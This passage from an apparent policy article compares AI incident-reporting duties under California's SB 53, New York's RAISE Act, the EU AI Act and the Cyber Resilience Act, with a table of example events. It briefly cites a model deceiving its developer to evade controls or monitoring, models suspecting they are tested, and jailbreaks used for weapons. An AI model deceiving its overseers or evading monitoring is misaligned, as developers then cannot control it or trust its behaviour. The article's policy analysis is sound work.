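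The fourth kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Since models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, a developer that saw such deception in a test would have good reason to look for it in ordinary use, where the developer would have to report it.

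New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to California's law. For large developers that operate in both states, the act will shorten the main reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice does, and developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories make a first report within two days if a model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025 but is still subject to the Act.

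The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a vulnerability in its product must also send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The Act clearly applies to an ordinary bug in installed software, such as the command-injection flaw in Claude Code, if attackers exploit it. It is doubtful that the Act applies to jailbreaks, because a model that people reach only through a website is mostly a service, and the Act's definition of an exploited vulnerability is aimed at people who break into somebody else's system.

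These examples show where the duties begin and end.

| Event | SB 53 | AI Act and Code | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher privately reports a universal jailbreak that nobody has misused | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Someone uses a jailbreak to make a chemical weapon that kills 60 people | Report | Report | Doubtful |
| Thieves copy a model's parameters, and nobody is hurt | No duty | Report | Possibly |
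| A chatbot flatters its users, and nobody suffers serious harm | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Attackers exploit a bug in an installed coding tool | Only if it leads to a critical incident | Only if it causes a serious incident | Report |

Most of the weaknesses that red teamers look for therefore don't have to be reported when someone finds them. The laws mainly require reports after harm or an attack, but finders and developers want to act sooner. Project Zero can publish a software flaw that is still unfixed after 90 days, which puts pressure on the vendor before anyone is hurt. A researcher who finds a jailbreak under a non-disclosure agreement can't publish it that way, and no regulator will ask about it.

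A duty to report every jailbreak would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. A narrower rule could require a confidential report within a few days for any universal jailbreak that gives real help with weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks, even if nobody has misused it. California already exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so its emergency office could receive these reports without exposing the details. Legislators would still need an agreed severity scale for biology and chemistry, which the CJS draft does not provide.

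The existing deadlines also start only when a developer discovers or becomes aware of an incident. They would not have helped anyone notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police sooner, and a developer that seldom searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report. A legal deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to look for incidents, or a channel for outsiders to report what the developer has missed.
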